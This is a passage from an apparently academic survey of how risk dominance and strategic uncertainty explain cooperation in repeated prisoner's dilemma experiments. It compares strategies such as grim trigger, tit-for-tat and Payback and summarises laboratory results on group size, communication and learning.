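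Always defecting is the natural strategy to compare with because it is the only one that guarantees a player at least *P* in every round, whatever the partner does. Grim trigger is the least risky cooperative strategy. Against a partner who always defects, every cooperative strategy loses *P* − *S* in the first round, but grim trigger loses nothing after that. It also punishes defection as harshly as possible. If any cooperative equilibrium risk-dominates always defecting in a pairwise comparison, grim trigger does.

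More forgiving strategies can give a very different result. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, begins by cooperating, then cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. Against a permanent defector, it cooperates in every second round and loses 13 each time. When *R* is 40 and δ is 0.75, two players who use it are in equilibrium, but its threshold belief against always defecting is 91%, compared with 27% for grim trigger. Raising *R* to 48 reduces the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift to 46%. Blonski and Spagnolo predict this kind of pattern, in which players can be more forgiving when cooperation is less risky.

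Calling cooperation risk-dominant therefore means that the *safest* way of cooperating is risk-dominant. It doesn't predict how people will actually cooperate, and it ignores outcomes between full cooperation and none. In five of Dal Bó and Fréchette's six games, every pair of average payoffs that the players could jointly reach can occur in some equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least *P*. In some of these equilibria, the players take turns defecting or cooperate only part of the time.

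### What tit-for-tat changes

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It earns the same payoff as grim trigger when each plays against itself or against always defecting. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat would not change in which of their games cooperation is risk-dominant. This holds as long as the comparison includes only two strategies, the cooperative one and always defecting.

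A third strategy can make a difference, however, because tit-for-tat forgives. Suppose a cautious player defects in the first round and then cooperates for good if the partner cooperated. A partner who always defects cannot exploit this player. A partner who plays tit-for-tat retaliates once, after which both cooperate. With *R* at 40 and δ at 0.75, the totals are:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
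|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 160 | 87 |
| **Defect first, then cooperate with cooperators** | 149 | 100 |
| **Always defect** | 125 | 100 |

The cautious strategy does at least as well as always defecting, whether the partner plays tit-for-tat or always defects. To prefer tit-for-tat to the cautious strategy, a player must be 54% sure that the partner plays tit-for-tat, compared with 27% to prefer it to always defecting. Neither tit-for-tat nor always defecting is therefore the best reply to an even mixture of the two.

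Blonski and Spagnolo acknowledge that a third strategy can affect such comparisons in finite games, but argue that this is not a concern here because the best reply to a mixture of grim trigger and always defect is one of those two strategies. This is right if the cooperative partner uses grim trigger, since a single defection then ends cooperation for good and there is no point in testing the partner first, but it does not hold if the partner forgives. The two-strategy calculation can therefore make cooperation look safer than it is in a population where a first defection has only mild consequences.

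Another weakness of tit-for-tat is that its threat to retaliate is not credible. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake. If the other retaliates, as the strategy requires, the two then take turns defecting and the retaliator can expect about 135, whereas ignoring the mistake would yield 160. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, note that tit-for-tat fails this kind of test at every continuation probability in the games they study. It also fails at every δ with payoffs of 50, 40, 25 and 12, because retaliating is worthwhile only if δ is below 0.36, while cooperating requires a δ of at least 0.40.

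### When players make mistakes

If players sometimes defect by accident, the choice of cooperative strategy matters even in a two-by-two table. Bigoni and colleagues examine an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber in which cooperating costs a player something and gives the partner a larger benefit. δ was 0.875 in every game. In most of the games, the computer reversed each intended choice with a fixed probability.

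Bigoni and colleagues add a strategy called Payback. If only one player defects, that player cooperates in the next round while the other defects, and then both return to cooperating. This compensates the victim and avoids the permanent breakdown of cooperation that occurs under grim trigger.

Without mistakes, Payback, tit-for-tat and grim trigger have the same risk-dominance threshold for δ, which is 0.40 in the game where the benefit is four times the cost. When the benefit is twice the cost and one choice in eight goes wrong, the threshold is 0.83 for Payback, 0.89 for tit-for-tat and 0.91 for grim trigger, so grim trigger is no longer the safest choice. The actual δ in that game is 0.875, so cooperation is risk-dominant if the economist puts Payback in the table, but not if the economist uses either of the other two strategies.

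### The same threshold without grim trigger

Breitmoser found an interpretation of the threshold that doesn't need the reduction. In what he calls a Semi-Grim equilibrium, players cooperate with a high probability if both cooperated in the last round and with a low probability if both defected. If only one defected, both players cooperate with the same intermediate probability, regardless of which one defected.

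People are willing to randomise only if cooperating and defecting are equally good. In the example, cooperating gives up 10 now if the partner cooperates and 13 if the partner defects, but it makes the partner more likely to cooperate in the next round. Meeting a cooperator instead of a defector is worth 38, the difference between *T* and *S*. Defecting against a cooperator and cooperating against a defector both lead to the intermediate probability of cooperation in the next round, so only the present payoffs differ.

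To make up for the sacrifices, the partner's probability of cooperating has to rise by 13/(38δ) between the low and the intermediate level, and by 10/(38δ) between the intermediate and the high one. The gap between the low and the high probability must therefore be 23/(38δ), which is 81 percentage points at a δ of 0.75 and 121 points at a δ of 0.5. Since the gap cannot exceed 100 points, the equilibrium exists only if δ is at least 23/38, which is also the threshold for risk dominance.

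Breitmoser shows that this Semi-Grim equilibrium also survives small disturbances to the payoffs and the possibility that players forget what happened in the last round. The equilibrium explains why the sucker's payoff should matter to experienced players, since players who randomise will sometimes cooperate while their partner defects. But always defecting is still an equilibrium above the threshold, so the existence of a Semi-Grim equilibrium gives a player no reason to expect the partner to use it.

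## Whether risk dominance explains cooperation in repeated dilemmas

Economists applying the theory of repeated games commonly assumed that people would cooperate whenever cooperation was an equilibrium. If strategic risk matters more, people should often defect even when cooperation is an equilibrium, and cooperation should be widespread only when it is worthwhile even for someone with little confidence in their partner. The sucker's payoff should also affect how often people cooperate, although it doesn't affect whether cooperation is an equilibrium.

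To test this in a laboratory, experimenters use a computer that, after each round, has the same two people play another with probability δ. The rounds played with one partner are called a match, and participants get a new partner after each match.

A fair test of either threshold needs experienced players, because δ affects cooperation more as people play more matches. Repetition seemed to matter little in early experiments. When Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised δ from 0.105 to 0.895 in 1978, first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%, but their participants played a single match in each treatment, against a computer program. Using later data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate in their survey that the same change would raise cooperation by about 14 percentage points in a person's first match, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth.

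### Six games and many partners

Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment provided them. In each session, between 12 and 20 New York University students played one version of the dilemma for about 50 minutes, completing 23 to 77 matches. Each of the six versions had three sessions, with 266 students in all. Only *R* and δ varied, and the other payoffs stayed at 50, 25 and 12. The table shows how many students cooperated in the first round of a match.

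| *R* | δ | Threshold belief for cooperating | First match | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | none | 34% | 10% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, the cooperation rate fell from 29% in matches that began within the first ten rounds of a session to less than 6% after 110 rounds. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, the rate fell from 31% to 22%. The rate rose only where cooperation was risk-dominant, from 47% to 71%.

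These averages support the claim about strategic risk, but they hide some results that don't fit it. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk-dominant, fewer people cooperated in the last match than in the first. The version with *R* at 48 and δ at 0.5 is the hardest to explain. In the first match, 57% cooperated, well above the 38% threshold at which cooperating became worthwhile, so cooperation should have spread, but it averaged 39%. In the other four versions with a threshold, cooperation moved as expected, falling where it started below the threshold and rising where it started above.

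The size of defection's basin of attraction also mattered more than whether it was above or below 50%, as it does in one-shot stag hunts. Once Dal Bó and Fréchette accounted for this size, knowing whether cooperation was an equilibrium, or risk-dominant, did not significantly improve their predictions of choices in the last match.

### Changing the sucker's payoff

All six versions had the same sucker's payoff, so they could not show its effect directly. Blonski and colleagues varied it in an experiment with 200 people, in ten sessions of 20. In the table, *g* is again the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating against a defector. The last column gives the share of participants who cooperated in the first round of their seventh match, from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey.

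| *g* | ℓ | δ | Cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = | Cooperation is risk-dominant from δ = | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 30% |

Only one person in 20 cooperated in the third game at a δ of 0.75, although the usual equilibrium condition implies that cooperation should be easiest there because the temptation to defect is smallest. Six in 20 cooperated in the same game when δ rose to 0.875, which made cooperation risk-dominant. Each row comes from a single session, so the exact percentages mean little, but a theory that ignores the sucker's payoff cannot explain results like these.

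One comparison also fits risk dominance poorly. Its threshold for δ depends only on the sum of *g* and ℓ, so it is 0.80 in a game where *g* is 0.5 and ℓ is 3.5, and also in a game where both are 2. At a δ of 0.75, 5% of people cooperated in the first game, but 32% of 68 people across two experiments cooperated in the second. The threshold beliefs, 58% in the first game and 67% in the second, predict more cooperation in the first. People may therefore mind exploitation more than the axiom of equal weights allows, although one session of 20 people is weak evidence for that.

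### Where risk dominance is not enough

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities, including one-shot games. It reports these rates of first-round cooperation:

| Cooperation is | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| An equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
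| Not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

In the seventh match, fewer than half of the participants cooperated in each of the 13 combinations where cooperation was not risk-dominant. But the same was true in 8 of the 19 combinations where it was risk-dominant. For example, when *R* was 32 and δ was 0.9, a player needed to be only 22% sure of a cooperative partner for cooperation to be the better choice, yet 30% of 168 people cooperated. When δ was 0.95, the threshold fell to 10%, and 60% of 36 people cooperated.

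In repeated dilemmas, risk dominance looks almost necessary for widespread cooperation but is clearly not sufficient. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in one-shot stag hunts, where risk dominance was usually enough to get people to choose Stag, but many groups also chose it when it was not risk-dominant. One reason may be that people in a stag hunt are shown the payoffs of the better equilibrium, while people in a repeated dilemma see only the payoffs of a single round and must work out what a conditional strategy would earn over a whole match.

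Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is very robust to doubt about what the partner will do. In their estimates from about 46,000 first-round choices, cooperation does not jump as the threshold belief falls below 50%. It starts to increase when the threshold is below about 41%, and the increase reaches about 30 percentage points when the threshold is 10%.

The survey can't show whether the size of defection's basin of attraction measures this robustness better than the margin by which δ exceeds the risk-dominance threshold, because the two measures have a correlation of −0.92 across the existing experiments. Almost any result that supports one also supports the other.

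### Matches with a known last round

When players know how many rounds a match will last, cooperation is not an equilibrium in the dilemma. Both players defect in the last round because their choices cannot affect any later round. Cooperating in the second-to-last round cannot change what happens in the last, so both defect in that round too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

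The threshold belief can still be calculated. Suppose the payoffs are 50, 40, 25 and 12 and a match lasts exactly eight rounds. Two grim-trigger players earn 320 each. A player who always defects earns 225 against grim trigger and 200 against another defector, and grim trigger earns 187 against a permanent defector. If these were the only two strategies, grim trigger would be worthwhile for anyone at least 12% sure that the partner was using it. With only two rounds, the threshold is 72%, the same as in a match of uncertain length with a δ of 0.5. But grim trigger is not an equilibrium of the full game, because a player who cooperates for seven rounds and defects in the eighth earns 330 against it.

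Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, pooled earlier experiments in which players knew which round was last, and added a new one. Contrary to what backward induction predicts, the parameters of the repeated game had a significant effect on how often people cooperated at the start. Much of this effect tracks the size of defection's basin of attraction. Backward induction better predicts how matches end. Cooperation always drops close to zero in the last round, and players who establish cooperation start defecting earlier as they gain experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that cooperation doesn't drop this way when the ending is random.

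This means the threshold applies more widely, but it also makes the threshold harder to interpret. If a criterion for choosing between equilibria predicts initial cooperation even where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, it must be measuring something more general, such as how much a player could gain or lose by trying to cooperate.

### Larger groups

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, designed a repeated dilemma in which it matters a great deal whether players expect their partners to act as a bloc or independently. If everyone else in the group cooperates, a player earns $20 by cooperating and $20 plus *X* by defecting. Otherwise, the player earns $11 minus *X* by cooperating and $11 by defecting. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.75.

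With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile if the chance that all the others are using grim trigger is at least *X*/27. If the others always make the same choice, each one's probability of cooperating must also be at least *X*/27. If three partners decide independently and each cooperates with probability *p*, all three cooperate with probability *p*³, so *p* must be at least the cube root of *X*/27.

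| Players | *X* | Threshold if the others decide independently | Threshold if the others act as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 33% |
| 2 | $1 | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 4% |

Experienced players behaved much as the version with independent decisions predicts. Adding two players while keeping *X* the same greatly reduced cooperation, but pairs with *X* at $9 cooperated about as much as groups of four with *X* at $1. The changes in group size and *X* thus roughly cancelled out, even though they have nothing in common except their effect on this threshold. This is stronger evidence for that version than another finding that large groups cooperate less.

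In one-shot games, Heinemann and colleagues found that people's choices fitted beliefs about the group's success better than beliefs about individual members. Boczoń and colleagues' results may be compatible with this, because their threshold predicted cooperation after the first round better than it predicted initial choices. If each of four people starts by cooperating with probability 70%, all four do so only 24% of the time, so most groups soon see cooperation fail. Players could learn how often larger groups fail even if they never thought about each partner separately.

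When the number of players changed between two and four halfway through a session, cooperation gradually moved to the usual level for the new group size. Boczoń and colleagues also tested groups of four that needed only two cooperators to succeed, which left players unsure which two should cooperate. Their model predicts lower cooperation in this case, and the evidence was broadly consistent with that.

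Martínez-Martínez and Normann varied group size from two to nine while holding constant the continuation probability needed for a cooperative equilibrium. Participants could change their choice at any moment during matches that lasted a minute on average. Cooperation fell steadily as groups grew, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. The equilibrium condition was the same for every group size, so it cannot explain this decline.

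But by their calculations, which assume that players can react within a tenth of a second, cooperation was also risk-dominant for every group size. With that reaction time and the most favourable of their three sets of payoffs, the threshold belief is 0.2% for pairs and 45% for groups of nine. If reacting takes a full second, the figures are about 2% and 60%, and cooperation is no longer risk-dominant in the largest groups. The index predicts the direction of the change well but not its size, since a threshold near zero should have produced almost universal cooperation in pairs.

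In further sessions, participants could choose any level between full defection and full cooperation, so someone worried about exploitation could begin by cooperating a little and risk less. Cooperation nevertheless fell sharply, and Martínez-Martínez and Normann suggest that intermediate choices caused conflict to escalate. With their neutral payoffs, a strategy that cooperates at half strength halves both the possible gain and the possible loss, so it has the same threshold belief as full cooperation. Strategic risk, measured this way, therefore does not explain the fall.

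### Learning from early partners

Early experience can explain why groups that play the same game diverge, which a theory based on payoffs alone cannot. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, students were more likely to start a match by cooperating if their partner in the previous match, usually a different person, had started that match by cooperating. The difference ranged from 7 to 34 percentage points and was largest when *R* was 40 and δ was 0.75.

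The length of earlier matches also mattered, although it was random. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that people are about six percentage points more likely to cooperate after a match of 15 rounds than after one of five. Most people are roughly right about δ. When Dal Bó asked participants in 2005 how long matches would last, their average guesses were 1.96 and 3.81 rounds, close to the true averages of two and four. Perhaps a long match gives people a better sense of how much they can earn by cooperating.

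Dal Bó and Fréchette tested this account with a learning model. Each simulated player begins with a belief about how many partners use tit-for-tat rather than always defecting, updates it after each match, and usually chooses the strategy with the higher expected payoff. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated the model from the students' choices and simulated 1,000 sessions of each game, running them well beyond the length of the experiment. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, it fell to about the level seen in one-shot games, and no simulated session reached full cooperation. With *R* at 48, average cooperation came close to 100% when δ was 0.75 but stayed at around 40%, as in the laboratory, when δ was 0.5.

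Drew Fudenberg and Gustav Karreskog Rehbinder later developed a simpler model, in which learning and payoffs affect only the first round of each match, and later choices depend only on the previous round. On data it had not been fitted to, the model predicted cooperation at least as well as more complicated models and machine-learning methods. Unlike a threshold, such a model can predict how a longer session will change behaviour.

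Defenders of the threshold can reply that players learn from what they earn, and that the payoffs that determine the threshold also determine whether cooperators or defectors earn more. This is a good reply, but it makes the threshold one part of a theory of learning. Predicting where a group will end up also requires knowing where it started and how strongly its members respond to a bad experience.

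### What players believe about their partners

The threshold gives the belief a player needs in order to cooperate, but players' actual beliefs have to be measured separately. In a 2024 paper, Masaki Aoyagi, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel asked participants during play how likely their partner was to cooperate. The answers were generally accurate, although participants were too pessimistic early in matches with a random ending. Participants who used different strategies also held different beliefs about their partners, and most of the strategies made sense given those beliefs.

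This supports the central assumption behind strategic risk, that people cooperate when they expect enough cooperation in return. It also reveals a gap in the theory, because two people with the same payoffs can both act sensibly and still choose differently. Participants tended to overestimate how many others used the same strategy as they did, so some of their beliefs may have come from their own inclinations rather than evidence.

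A more direct test is to change people's doubts about whether others will cooperate without changing the payoffs. Boczoń and colleagues chose a version of their game in which fewer than 1% of choices after the first round were cooperative. When they let groups chat freely before each match, cooperation rose to 95% in the first round and 80% afterwards. In another treatment, they lowered the continuation probability so that cooperation was at best barely an equilibrium, and chatting did not lead to lasting cooperation.

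The second treatment counts against the idea that chatting simply makes people kinder. Together, the two results are among the best evidence that doubt about others is a cause of defection. They also show that the ordinary threshold stops being useful when players can talk, because it depends only on payoffs and δ and so is the same with or without a conversation. In games with communication, Andres's separate critical value of δ helped predict cooperation.

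The order of moves can also reduce strategic uncertainty. If one player moves second in each round, that player sees whether the partner has cooperated and never has to accept the sucker's payoff. According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann, two teams have worked out how this changes strategic uncertainty and have confirmed the effects in experiments.

However, people often do not play as the theory predicts even when they have no doubt about their opponent's strategy. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told participants that their opponent was a computer program that would follow grim trigger. They had no human partner to misjudge or feel sorry for, and only needed to work out whether cooperating was worthwhile. Only 1–3% made the choice that theory predicts in every round, and 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time.

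These are strict standards, and someone who makes an occasional mistake may still understand the game fairly well. But strategic risk can't cause mistakes against an opponent whose strategy is known. So some of the defection in ordinary experiments, including those with a very low threshold, is probably due to confusion, experimentation or a failure to see the long-run gain.

### Concern for others and attitudes to risk

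People might also cooperate because they care about their partner. This would explain why a few continue to cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, where no belief about the partner makes it profitable. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) compares participants' cooperation with their behaviour in the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to another. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey reports that generous people cooperated more than others only when cooperation was not an equilibrium. Most participants said their motive was to earn the most points in the long run.

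In an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens, people could make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. They cooperated less in a last round, and few returned a partner's cooperation when the match was about to end. Most cooperation in repeated dilemmas thus seems intended to influence the partner's future behaviour.

*A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, by Melis Kartal and Wieland Müller, proposes a theory in which people have some taste for cooperation but also worry about its strategic risk. Kartal and Müller argue that this explains how cooperation varies across games, and that a theory of pure material self-interest does not. A defender of the threshold could accept much of this, because not knowing how much a partner likes to cooperate is a form of strategic uncertainty. But predicting cooperation would then require measuring those tastes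 as well as the payoffs.

Despite its name, risk dominance does not seem to affect cooperation through a general dislike of gambling. One study in the survey found that risk-averse people cooperated less, but three others found no reliable relationship. Gender, patience and training in economics had no consistent effect either. However, people who cooperated in the first round of their first match were about 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of later matches. In one experiment, this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the players had talked and agreed to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that the important trait may be how a person reacts to doubt about others.

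### Which strategies people use

The threshold calculation assumes that everyone either uses grim trigger or always defects. Real players use only a somewhat wider range of strategies. In the survey, always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for most strategies in 15 of 17 treatments. Win-stay, lose-shift, which theorists have often recommended, is rare.

Tit-for-tat was the most common cooperative strategy in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment. They inferred this from the students' choices, which is difficult because tit-for-tat and grim trigger produce the same choices until somebody defects. When they later asked participants to specify complete strategies, grim trigger was often at least as popular as tit-for-tat.

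Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, fits neither of the threshold calculation's categories, permanent defector and cooperator. When participants specified their strategies, up to 14% chose it. First-round defection therefore overstates how many people have given up on cooperation.

Breitmoser (2015) argues that a mixed strategy called Semi-Grim describes most experienced players better than any pure strategy. A player using Semi-Grim usually repeats their choice if both players made the same one in the previous round, and randomises if only one defected.

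In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that, once people have played four matches, one of five pure strategies fits every choice a player makes in 84% of cases in matches of more than one round, and in 79% of cases in matches of more than two. These rates are high, but many of the matches are too short to distinguish the theories. In a two-round match, the five strategies together rule out only defecting after mutual cooperation and cooperating after mutual defection, and Breitmoser's players rarely do either. The useful evidence comes from longer matches in which the partners began with different choices.

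### Prediction and explanation

An index can predict cooperation without describing how people reason. Few people in these experiments can have calculated the payoffs of grim trigger, derived a threshold and compared it with their beliefs about the other player. They may instead have tried cooperating and then done it more or less often depending on how much they earned. If cooperation earns more than defection only when enough people cooperate, people who learn this way will behave as if they were using the threshold.

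Boczoń and colleagues replaced the human participants with learning algorithms of the kind that companies use to set prices. In the long run, the algorithms reproduced the direction and size of both the earlier results for pairs and the new results for larger groups. The algorithms adjust their choices according to past payoffs, and nothing in them corresponds to fear of exploitation.

Breitmoser's equilibrium has the same threshold as risk dominance, so an experiment that finds more cooperation above that threshold supports both accounts equally well. In the risk-dominance account, players choose a strategy once under uncertainty, while in Breitmoser's they randomise throughout the match. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at what people do after one partner defects.

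The threshold also predicts the behaviour of experienced groups much better than it predicts first choices. In the first match of the 2011 experiment, 54% of students cooperated in a game where they needed to be 72% sure of their partner, and only 37% did so in one where 27% was enough. If students had arrived already weighing strategic risk as the theory describes, cooperation should have been higher in the second game. Over the whole session it was higher there, averaging 61% compared with 19% in the first game.
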